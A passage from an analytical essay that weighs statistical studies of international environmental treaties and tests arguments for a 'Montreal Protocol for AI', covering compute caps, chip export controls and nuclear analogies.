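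This recipe depends on the assumption that treaties with trade measures but poor knowledge would fail, since none of the 12 treaties had that combination. If the researcher assumes instead that such treaties would succeed, then trade measures alone are enough for success, and this shorter recipe also fits the 12 treaties.

The results can also change with the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Suppose that experts scored knowledge from 0 to 10 and the researcher counted 6 or more as good. Both treaties with good knowledge and trade measures but no payments scored exactly 6, and the others with good knowledge scored higher. If the researcher raises the cut-off to 7, those two treaties count as successes with trade measures alone. If the researcher again assumes that untried combinations fail, there are now two recipes for success, either all three factors together or trade measures without the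 other two. Good knowledge was part of the only recipe before, but now one recipe doesn't include it.

### Two large collections of treaties

Arild Underdal and Oran Young had disagreed about the Oslo-Potsdam score. Each had helped to run a project that turned case studies of treaties into data. With Helmut Breitmeier, they later compared the projects' results in an article, *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011), which uses "regime" to mean a treaty together with its rules, institutions and later changes.

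| | Oslo-Seattle Project | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Cases after splitting regimes into parts and periods | 44, of which 37 were usable | 92 |
| Coding | based on the project's own case studies | two experts for 80 cases and one for 12, giving 172 codings |

Both collections include the ozone treaty, along with treaties on whaling and oil pollution. The Oslo-Seattle Project also covers satellite communications and nuclear weapons.

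The project found that when a problem was well understood, interests did not conflict badly and the regime had a high capacity to solve problems, the regime had a 95 percent chance of greatly improving how governments and companies behave. "Capacity" covers the regime's institutions, the balance of power among its members, and leadership. The chance was 11 percent when the problem was poorly understood, interests conflicted sharply and capacity was low.

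The contrast is large, but knowledge, conflict and capacity all change at once, so these odds cannot show how much each contributes. The odds may also depend on very few cases. If 19 to 1 is a simple count of 20 cases, changing one success to a failure would make the odds 18 to 2, or 9 to 1.

In QCA of the Oslo-Seattle data, good knowledge was part of every successful combination but one, and in the Regimes Database it was part of all of them. It was not sufficient in either, and the Regimes Database contains many combinations that failed despite good knowledge. Since experts rated most problems as fairly well understood, knowledge would often appear in successful combinations even if it made little difference. Its presence in nearly all of them is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it seems, though that does not make knowledge trivial.

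Breitmeier and colleagues warn that their QCA results depend on the cut-offs and that some come from very few observations. When they analysed all the cases in the Regimes Database, they accepted a combination only if at least five observations supported it. With that minimum, their first three models produced no route to high compliance. A minimum of three would have produced routes for all three models, each including good knowledge. For one group of only 12 Oslo-Seattle cases, they lowered the minimum to one observation.

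The two projects' results on leadership at first differed. In the Oslo-Seattle data, regimes did better when the governments pressing for strong rules (the "pushers") were powerful, but in the Regimes Database they did slightly worse. The gap narrowed once the researchers separated cases by how much members' interests conflicted. Where interests conflicted most, the correlation between pushers' power and compliance was 0.53, but where interests largely agreed, it was −0.14. This would fit the ozone talks of 1987, when the United States overcame European resistance. However, the pattern reverses if conflict is measured by members' temptation to cheat.

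Differences in judgement also affect the coding. For regimes that appear in both collections, coders often disagreed about who held power, and in about 70 percent of these disagreements the Regimes Database put pushers in the stronger position. Lieberson warned about such measurement errors. The coders also knew how each treaty had turned out, so hindsight may have affected their ratings of knowledge and leadership.

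Splitting regimes into parts produces more cases, but not as much more information. The ozone treaty before and after 1990 had many of the same members, chemicals and negotiators. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the average number per regime, and r is the correlation between cases from the same regime. If r is 0.5, which is only a guess, and every regime contributed equally, the 37 Oslo-Seattle cases carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the 172 codings about as much as 41. The codings overlap even more than this calculation assumes, because many are two experts' opinions of the same events.

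Breitmeier and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict changes within a regime from one period to the next. The models predicted 72 percent of the improvements in behaviour in the Oslo-Seattle data and 80 percent of the improvements in compliance in the Regimes Database, although fewer than half of the improvements they predicted in the second case took place. They missed every decline that occurred, and all the declines they predicted were false alarms. So the conditions that help a regime improve may be a poor guide to what makes one deteriorate, as the ozone treaty did for a while when illegal production of CFC-11 resumed.

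*Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) explains why comparing even a much larger collection of treaties could mislead researchers. Governments design treaties to suit the problems they face. A few factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species. That difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce and also influenced the enforcement rules that governments chose. A researcher who finds that treaties with certain rules work better may only have found that governments adopt those rules for easier problems.

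Mitchell criticises the Oslo-Seattle Project for deliberately choosing treaties on very different problems, because the type of problem and the design of the treaty then vary together. He would compare treaties on similar problems, such as the agreements on tuna fishing. The ozone treaty is hard to match this way because few other treaties have dealt with a handful of replaceable industrial chemicals.

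### Good knowledge without proof

If good knowledge is part of nearly every successful combination, how could governments sign the ozone treaty before scientists had proved what caused the Antarctic hole?

Part of the answer is that the two projects measured what happened after signing, including whether behaviour changed, whether members complied and whether the problem became smaller. Most of the cuts in CFCs came after 1988, when the evidence was much stronger. Good knowledge could therefore have been necessary for the cuts but not for signing the treaty.

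A problem can also be well understood before anyone has proved its cause. In 1987 chemists knew how chlorine destroys ozone, and scientists from several countries had agreed on an assessment. A coder could reasonably call that good knowledge. A stricter coder might wait for proof of the cause, which could take a long time. Grundmann points out that even the Ozone Trends Panel of 1988 agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but not on why. Coders who must choose yes or no could therefore choose either for the 1987 ozone treaty.

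Treaties also produce knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regimes in the two collections averaged 0.82 and 0.78 for improving knowledge, but 0.46 and 0.63 for reducing the problem. The ozone regime began with a promise to cooperate on research. Some successful regimes may therefore have good knowledge partly because they ran successful research programmes, which would make knowledge a result of the regime as well as a cause of its success.

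The projects support the claim that treaties work better when governments understand the problem, but they provide no evidence that governments should wait for proof before signing.

### Treaties whose effects researchers have measured

Another approach is to collect studies that measured treaties' effects instead of using experts' ratings. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues found 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Environmental treaties, like those on human rights and security, had no measurable effect overall.

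Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. By enforcement, Poirier and Hoffman mean measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The finding on enforcement gives some support to the ozone treaty's trade measures, which also penalized countries, though for staying out of the treaty. However, Breitmeier and colleagues found that regimes relying on enforcement did about as well as those that helped members to comply. Mitchell's objection applies here too, because governments may accept tough enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply.

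The average effect of environmental treaties is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. If one treaty in ten works very well and the other nine have no effect, the average will be small and hard to detect. Hoffman and colleagues also found no measurable effect for treaties negotiated through UN agencies, yet governments negotiated the ozone treaty through UNEP. The ozone treaty may be an exception, or researchers may not have studied similar treaties well enough to find their effects. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties lack rigorous studies.

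The pooling method also limits what the review can show. The review converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 5, gets a Z of 2, and so does one that cut it by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.5. Z-statistics can therefore help test whether a treaty had any effect, but they are a poor way to compare how much different treaties achieved.

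Writers have also exaggerated the scope of the review. *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. That is roughly how many treaties exist, but the team reviewed 224 studies, which covered far fewer treaties.

Many studies measure a treaty's effect by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not. The ozone treaty's success makes this harder because every country eventually joined, but researchers can still use the years when some remained outside. Ngo and Tiwari take a similar approach to climate treaties, using the different dates on which countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol and its later amendment. They describe earlier findings on these treaties as inconclusive and suggest that ignoring the dates may be one reason. Comparisons based on dates can still mislead, since a country may join when it already expects its emissions to fall.

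Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) selected cases for closer study from a historical dataset of nearly 700 environmental agreements. They focused on ambitious goals with little legal force, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but the same design could help test explanations of the ozone treaty's success. A researcher could select treaties with trade measures or payments, and only then look at their outcomes, to avoid starting with the famous successes. The dataset would still leave out negotiations that ended without an agreement.

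## Checking an argument for a "Montreal Protocol for AI"

Several proposals to limit artificial intelligence cite the ozone treaty as a precedent. Most concern the largest AI models, which companies train by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust a model to fit enormous amounts of data. For example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its conclusion lists the move away from CFCs among cases in which countries jointly restricted a dangerous technology.

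People who call for a "Montreal Protocol for AI" may use the ozone treaty as proof that such an agreement is possible, as a source of design ideas, or as the basis for a forecast that the same measures would work for AI. Pessimists also make a forecast when they argue that AI lacks something the ozone treaty needed. A forecast requires far more evidence than the other two uses, and a writer can easily switch from one use to another.

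### Possibility, design and forecast

A single case is enough to prove that something is possible. Hausenloy and colleagues use the ozone treaty this way, and they say that their paper does not examine whether their own plan is politically feasible. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker presented a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The speaker was just as careful, calling the Montreal Protocol an interesting precedent but wanting listeners to conclude only that such things "have been done before to some extent".

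The argument must also describe the event accurately. A little over twenty countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, not to end it. The web page for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) instead describes representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" coming to Montreal to sign a phase-out. The figure of 198 is the treaty's later membership (the UN has 193 members). Anyone who believes that the whole world signed a ban two years after the discovery of the ozone hole will expect too much of AI negotiations.

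Borrowing a design idea from the treaty requires evidence of what the clause did, but the clause can be worth copying even if the treaty would have succeeded without it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows the ozone negotiators' two stages, in which governments promised research in 1985 and accepted limits in 1987, but puts the limits first. Governments would immediately cap the computing power used in training, and a new organisation would then have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. Finke argues that the limits could not wait for the research because AI development is fast and exponential, while ozone loss was slow and roughly linear.

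Finke also notes that the ozone treaty offers no model for ending limits on AI. Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will end one day, but none of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed, including the ozone treaty, sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The ozone negotiators had little need for such conditions, since few people would want CFCs back once they had good replacements.

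Someone who uses the ozone treaty to forecast that a measure would work for AI has to show that the measure worked for ozone, that AI negotiators could use it too, that it would work in the same way, and that whatever helped it then would help it again. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41 percent. An AI treaty might still succeed for other reasons, but the ozone treaty would not be evidence for those reasons.

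### Five questions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that a policy that worked in one place will work in another only if it can play the same causal role there and has the same kind of support. In one of her examples, an experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state, but the results were disappointing, partly because it had too few qualified teachers and classrooms. In Mackie's terms, small classes were a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, and California had copied only that part.

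Applied to the ozone treaty, Cartwright's point leads to five questions.

1. Which ozone outcome does the argument mean: the signing, the membership, the tighter rules, the fall in production or the recovery of the ozone layer?
2. Is there evidence that the factor helped to cause that outcome, beyond its having been present?
3. Is the factor present in AI? A circumstance, such as a small number of producers, has to exist already. For a clause, such as payments, it is enough that negotiators could write one.
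4. Would the factor work through the same mechanism in AI?
5. What else did the factor depend on, and does AI have that too?

The answer to each question is "passed", "failed" or "unknown". If an argument fails the first because it names no outcome, the reader can choose the outcome that best suits the argument and continue. If it fails the fourth or fifth, the ozone treaty is no evidence that the measure would succeed in AI, though the measure might still succeed.

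### Consensus, alternatives and payments

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) survey the dangers of AI and briefly discuss what AI governance could learn from other fields. They write that the ozone treaty shows cooperation can work when there is "clear scientific consensus on risks", "identifiable alternative technologies" and economic arrangements that deal with unequal costs.

| Factor | 1. Outcome named | 2. Helped to cause it | 3. Present or possible in AI | 4. Same mechanism | 5. Support in place |
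|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | failed | unknown | failed | unknown | unknown |
| Alternative technologies | failed | passed | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Economic arrangements | passed | passed | passed | failed | unknown |

Grey and Segerie do not say which outcome they mean for the first two factors. The fall in production fits both best, because governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole and before companies had finished developing substitutes.

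Scientists did agree when most of the cuts were made, but by then companies were also developing substitutes and expecting stricter laws, so it is hard to tell how much the scientific consensus contributed. Experts have no comparable consensus on the risks of AI. Grey and Segerie themselves cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI within 100 years at 14.4 percent on average, with individual answers ranging from almost zero to near certainty. Among the well-known experts they list, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.9 percent and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent.

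Hundreds of experts signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but people can agree with that while disagreeing about the size and source of the risk. The joint ozone assessment of 1986 went further by giving governments an agreed account of the chemistry that they could use to justify controls. That account was not enough to persuade European governments, so an AI assessment would probably also need public pressure or cooperative companies.

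Alternative technologies do better on the second question, since replacements clearly helped end the use of CFCs in refrigerators. "Identifiable" is also accurate, because chemists had identified promising molecules by 1987. In AI it is less clear what would count as an alternative. One candidate is a safer kind of AI, which MAGIC's researchers would try to design, but Hausenloy and colleagues conceded in 2023 that there was little evidence yet for safer designs. Chemists looking for CFC substitutes knew that a good one would probably resemble a CFC with less chlorine, and they could expect regulation to create customers for it. A treaty might also create customers for safer AI, but nobody has an equally good idea of what to look for.

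Grey and Segerie are more specific about economic arrangements, which they say made cooperation attractive to developing countries. The Multilateral Fund is the best-supported explanation for why China and India joined, and AI negotiators could set up a fund too. But the ozone fund covered costs that accountants could calculate, such as the extra expense of making a refrigerator without CFCs. A country that held back on AI might give up economic growth or military strength, which are much harder to value in money. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, also have the leading AI companies, and a fund for poorer countries would give them no reason to agree.

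Hausenloy and colleagues propose offering members a share in the benefits of AI instead. That might work, but it is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence. The trade ban and rich countries' willingness to pay also helped the ozone payments work.

Grey and Segerie do not claim that AI meets their three conditions. They suggest that AI governance could benefit from similar approaches, but warn that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Their passage is reasonable as a source of design ideas, though it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

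### Indicators and trade measures

A reader of the 2026 forum post *What AI governance can learn from climate* asked which lessons people working on AI could act on. Josephine Schwab, who wrote the post and leads a research team at Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Governance Taskforce, replied with three suggestions, two of which rely on the ozone treaty. One is to make tests of AI models' capabilities legally binding before release, because the treaty worked when scientists gave policymakers "specific, measurable indicators to act on". The other is to make opting out expensive, as the treaty did with its trade measures.

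| Factor | 1. Outcome named | 2. Helped to cause it | 3. Present or possible in AI | 4. Same mechanism | 5. Support in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable indicators | failed | unknown | failed | failed | unknown |
| Trade measures | passed | unknown | passed | unknown | unknown |

The ozone limits were measurable, but according to Dugoua, the 1987 targets reflected what industry thought it could achieve, so scientists did not simply supply a threshold for governments to adopt. Kyoto also had exact targets, and they were not enough to make it succeed. Measurable limits may well have helped the ozone treaty, but its success does not show how much they helped.

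AI developers and outside evaluators already test models for dangerous capabilities, but there is no agreed threshold, and Schwab acknowledges that the speed of AI development has made one hard to set. It is also hard to choose what to limit. A tonne of a given CFC does much the same damage whoever makes it, so a limit on tonnes is both easy to check and close to the harm itself. Finke argues that AI negotiators will usually have to trade one of these qualities for the other. A limit on computing power is relatively easy to check, but models can also improve through better data and algorithms. A limit on capabilities would be closer to the harm, but nobody has defined capability levels that would hold up if developers tried to get round them.

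Air sampling also provided an independent check on the ozone limits, revealing illegal CFC-11 that no government had reported. It cannot detect a secret training run. Inspectors might be able to track chips and large data centres instead, although no treaty has yet tried this.

Schwab's argument for trade measures is about membership, and contrasts the ozone treaty with the Paris Agreement on climate, which "failed partly because exit from the Agreement was costless". Finke's account of the Paris Agreement gives a reason to doubt this. Only the United States has left, but by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due in February. Nearly all the countries that fell short were still members, so a penalty for leaving would not have affected them.

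The ozone treaty's trade measures probably helped bring in more members, though they were a weak threat to countries with their own CFC factories. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the payments.

The obvious equivalent for AI is a limit on the supply of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 plan, "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate AI at home, share its benefits and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. The United States already restricts chips on its own. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

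Such restrictions seem to have some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres.

A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining, but there is no AI treaty for China to join, so the chip rules cannot yet reward membership. They may also encourage China to build its own chip supply, which would weaken any later trade threat, as China's own CFC factories weakened the ozone treaty's. A treaty's trade measures would therefore work best if its members controlled most of the supply and offered outsiders something for joining. Schwab adds "serious issue linkage" as a condition, meaning that governments would have to tie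 AI to other matters they care about.

### "AI has no substitute, so a treaty must fail"

In September 2024 Tom Dlal marked the ozone treaty's anniversary in a forum post. One commenter replied that ozone loss had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were very few factories and substitution was easy. The commenter concluded that it was a misleading model for harder problems such as AI. A stricter version of this argument is that the ozone treaty succeeded because CFCs had substitutes, that AI has none, and that an AI treaty must therefore fail. The same five questions apply to this forecast.

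It fails the first test because it doesn't say what "succeeded" means, and it fails the second on either of the most likely meanings, that countries signed the treaty or that they phased out the chemicals. Finished substitutes came too late to explain the signing, and developed countries stopped making halons before they had good substitutes, by recycling their stocks and wasting less. Substitutes made the phase-out of CFCs much easier, but the ozone record does not show that a phase-out always needs them.

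Whether AI lacks a substitute depends on what the treaty limits and whom it affects. Finke expects that under a cap on training, people could keep using models at least as powerful as today's. MAGIC would also exempt narrow systems, such as those that analyze medical images. For a programmer who wants help with code, today's model is a fair substitute for next year's. Existing models are better than the halon stocks in one respect, because using a model does not deplete it.

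However, a model that everyone has cannot put a government militarily ahead of its rivals or a company ahead of its competitors. The premise is therefore false for many users of AI but close to true for some of the governments and companies whose agreement a treaty would need, so the answer to the third question is "unknown". The answer to the fourth is also "unknown", because CFC substitutes both lowered the cost of compliance and gave producers something new to sell, whereas existing AI models would lower that cost for many users but might not satisfy developers who want to sell better ones.

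The argument is weakest on the fifth question. The lack of a substitute would doom the treaty only if nothing else could make up for it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which Finke describes, is a counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their ability to launch nuclear weapons, although neither had a harmless replacement for the missiles it gave up, and each gained from the other's cuts.

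Such agreements can collapse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions another American-Soviet missile treaty, signed in 1987 with no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. It is sensible to worry that the lack of a substitute may make a treaty harder to reach and keep, but the claim that a treaty without one "must fail" is false.

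### Few developers, but close followers

Another commenter in the same thread replied that AI is also concentrated in only a handful of leading companies, "all in the same country", so pausing them for a while would be fairly easy.

In December 2026 this is still true of the very best models. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). All three companies are American, whereas five companies in four countries dominated CFC production.

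However, Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest of them in early December. If only the American companies paused and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months.

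The small number of CFC producers also helped because most users needed fresh supplies, so governments could cut CFC use by controlling a few factories. By contrast, people can copy an open-weight model without going back to its developer. This difference matters less for a treaty that limits the training of future models than for one that tries to withdraw existing ones.

Any lasting agreement would thus have to include China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some proposals favour treaties between two states, because these may be more feasible in the short term than treaties among many. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account included a call for AI to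 stay under human control. Governments had achieved more on ozone by 1985, when they signed the Vienna Convention.

### What defenders of the analogy can answer

People who cite the ozone treaty could object that hardly any lesson from history would pass all five questions. Governments have to decide what to do about AI without waiting for better evidence, and "unknown" does not mean "no". One reply in the Dlal thread makes the related point that even a past success with few parallels to a current problem can correct a tendency to underrate what political will can achieve.

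This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the analogy altogether. How much evidence a negotiator needs depends on how much harm the decision could do. If adding trade measures to a draft treaty has little downside, it makes sense to include them even though their effect on the ozone treaty is uncertain. Refusing to sign any treaty without them would be reasonable only with good evidence that a treaty needs them to succeed, and the ozone record does not provide that. Pessimists need equally strong evidence before they advise governments not to negotiate.

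Defenders can also say that an analogy between two problems can be useful even if the problems are not alike. Hatz argues this about comparisons with nuclear weapons, which are even more common in writing about AI.

### The same reasoning about nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts such as deterrence, highlight past mistakes to avoid, and make people more willing to discuss radical policies.

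The last of these resembles the argument from possibility, but the nuclear example is weaker evidence than the ozone treaty. After the Second World War, governments seriously discussed placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The American version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. This episode is evidence that great powers can discuss such an idea, while the ozone treaty is evidence that governments can sign and largely carry out a global phase-out.

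People have also drawn opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, since the American military concealed the project's nature from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, stresses that Soviet spies infiltrated the project, and concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. The two accounts are compatible because the project stayed hidden from the public but not from a rival government. An AI facility that has to keep its models from rival governments would need better secrecy than the Manhattan Project achieved.

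But Ord's conclusion is a forecast based on one case, and Ord acknowledges that history has no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, two other scholars in the review, also warn about relying on a single example.

The Baruch Plan's failure, like the ozone treaty's success, has many proposed explanations. The works that Hatz reviews blame Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. So much else changed in those 22 years that the comparison cannot show why the plan failed, just as comparing 1985 with 1987 cannot show why the ozone treaty succeeded. Their warning that a rival will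 reject a plan that locks in another country's lead is still plausible, mainly because rivals have behaved that way in many other cases.

Hatz also considers it a valuable lesson to discover that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI. That discovery is useful, but it comes from studying how the policy worked and what AI is like, not from the policy's success. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, compare advanced chips with uranium. Both are physical inputs that governments can try to control, and only a few suppliers make the chips. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a finished model can leak in a way that has no close nuclear parallel. Sastry and colleagues therefore borrow the general idea of controlling an input without assuming that nuclear safeguards would work for chips.
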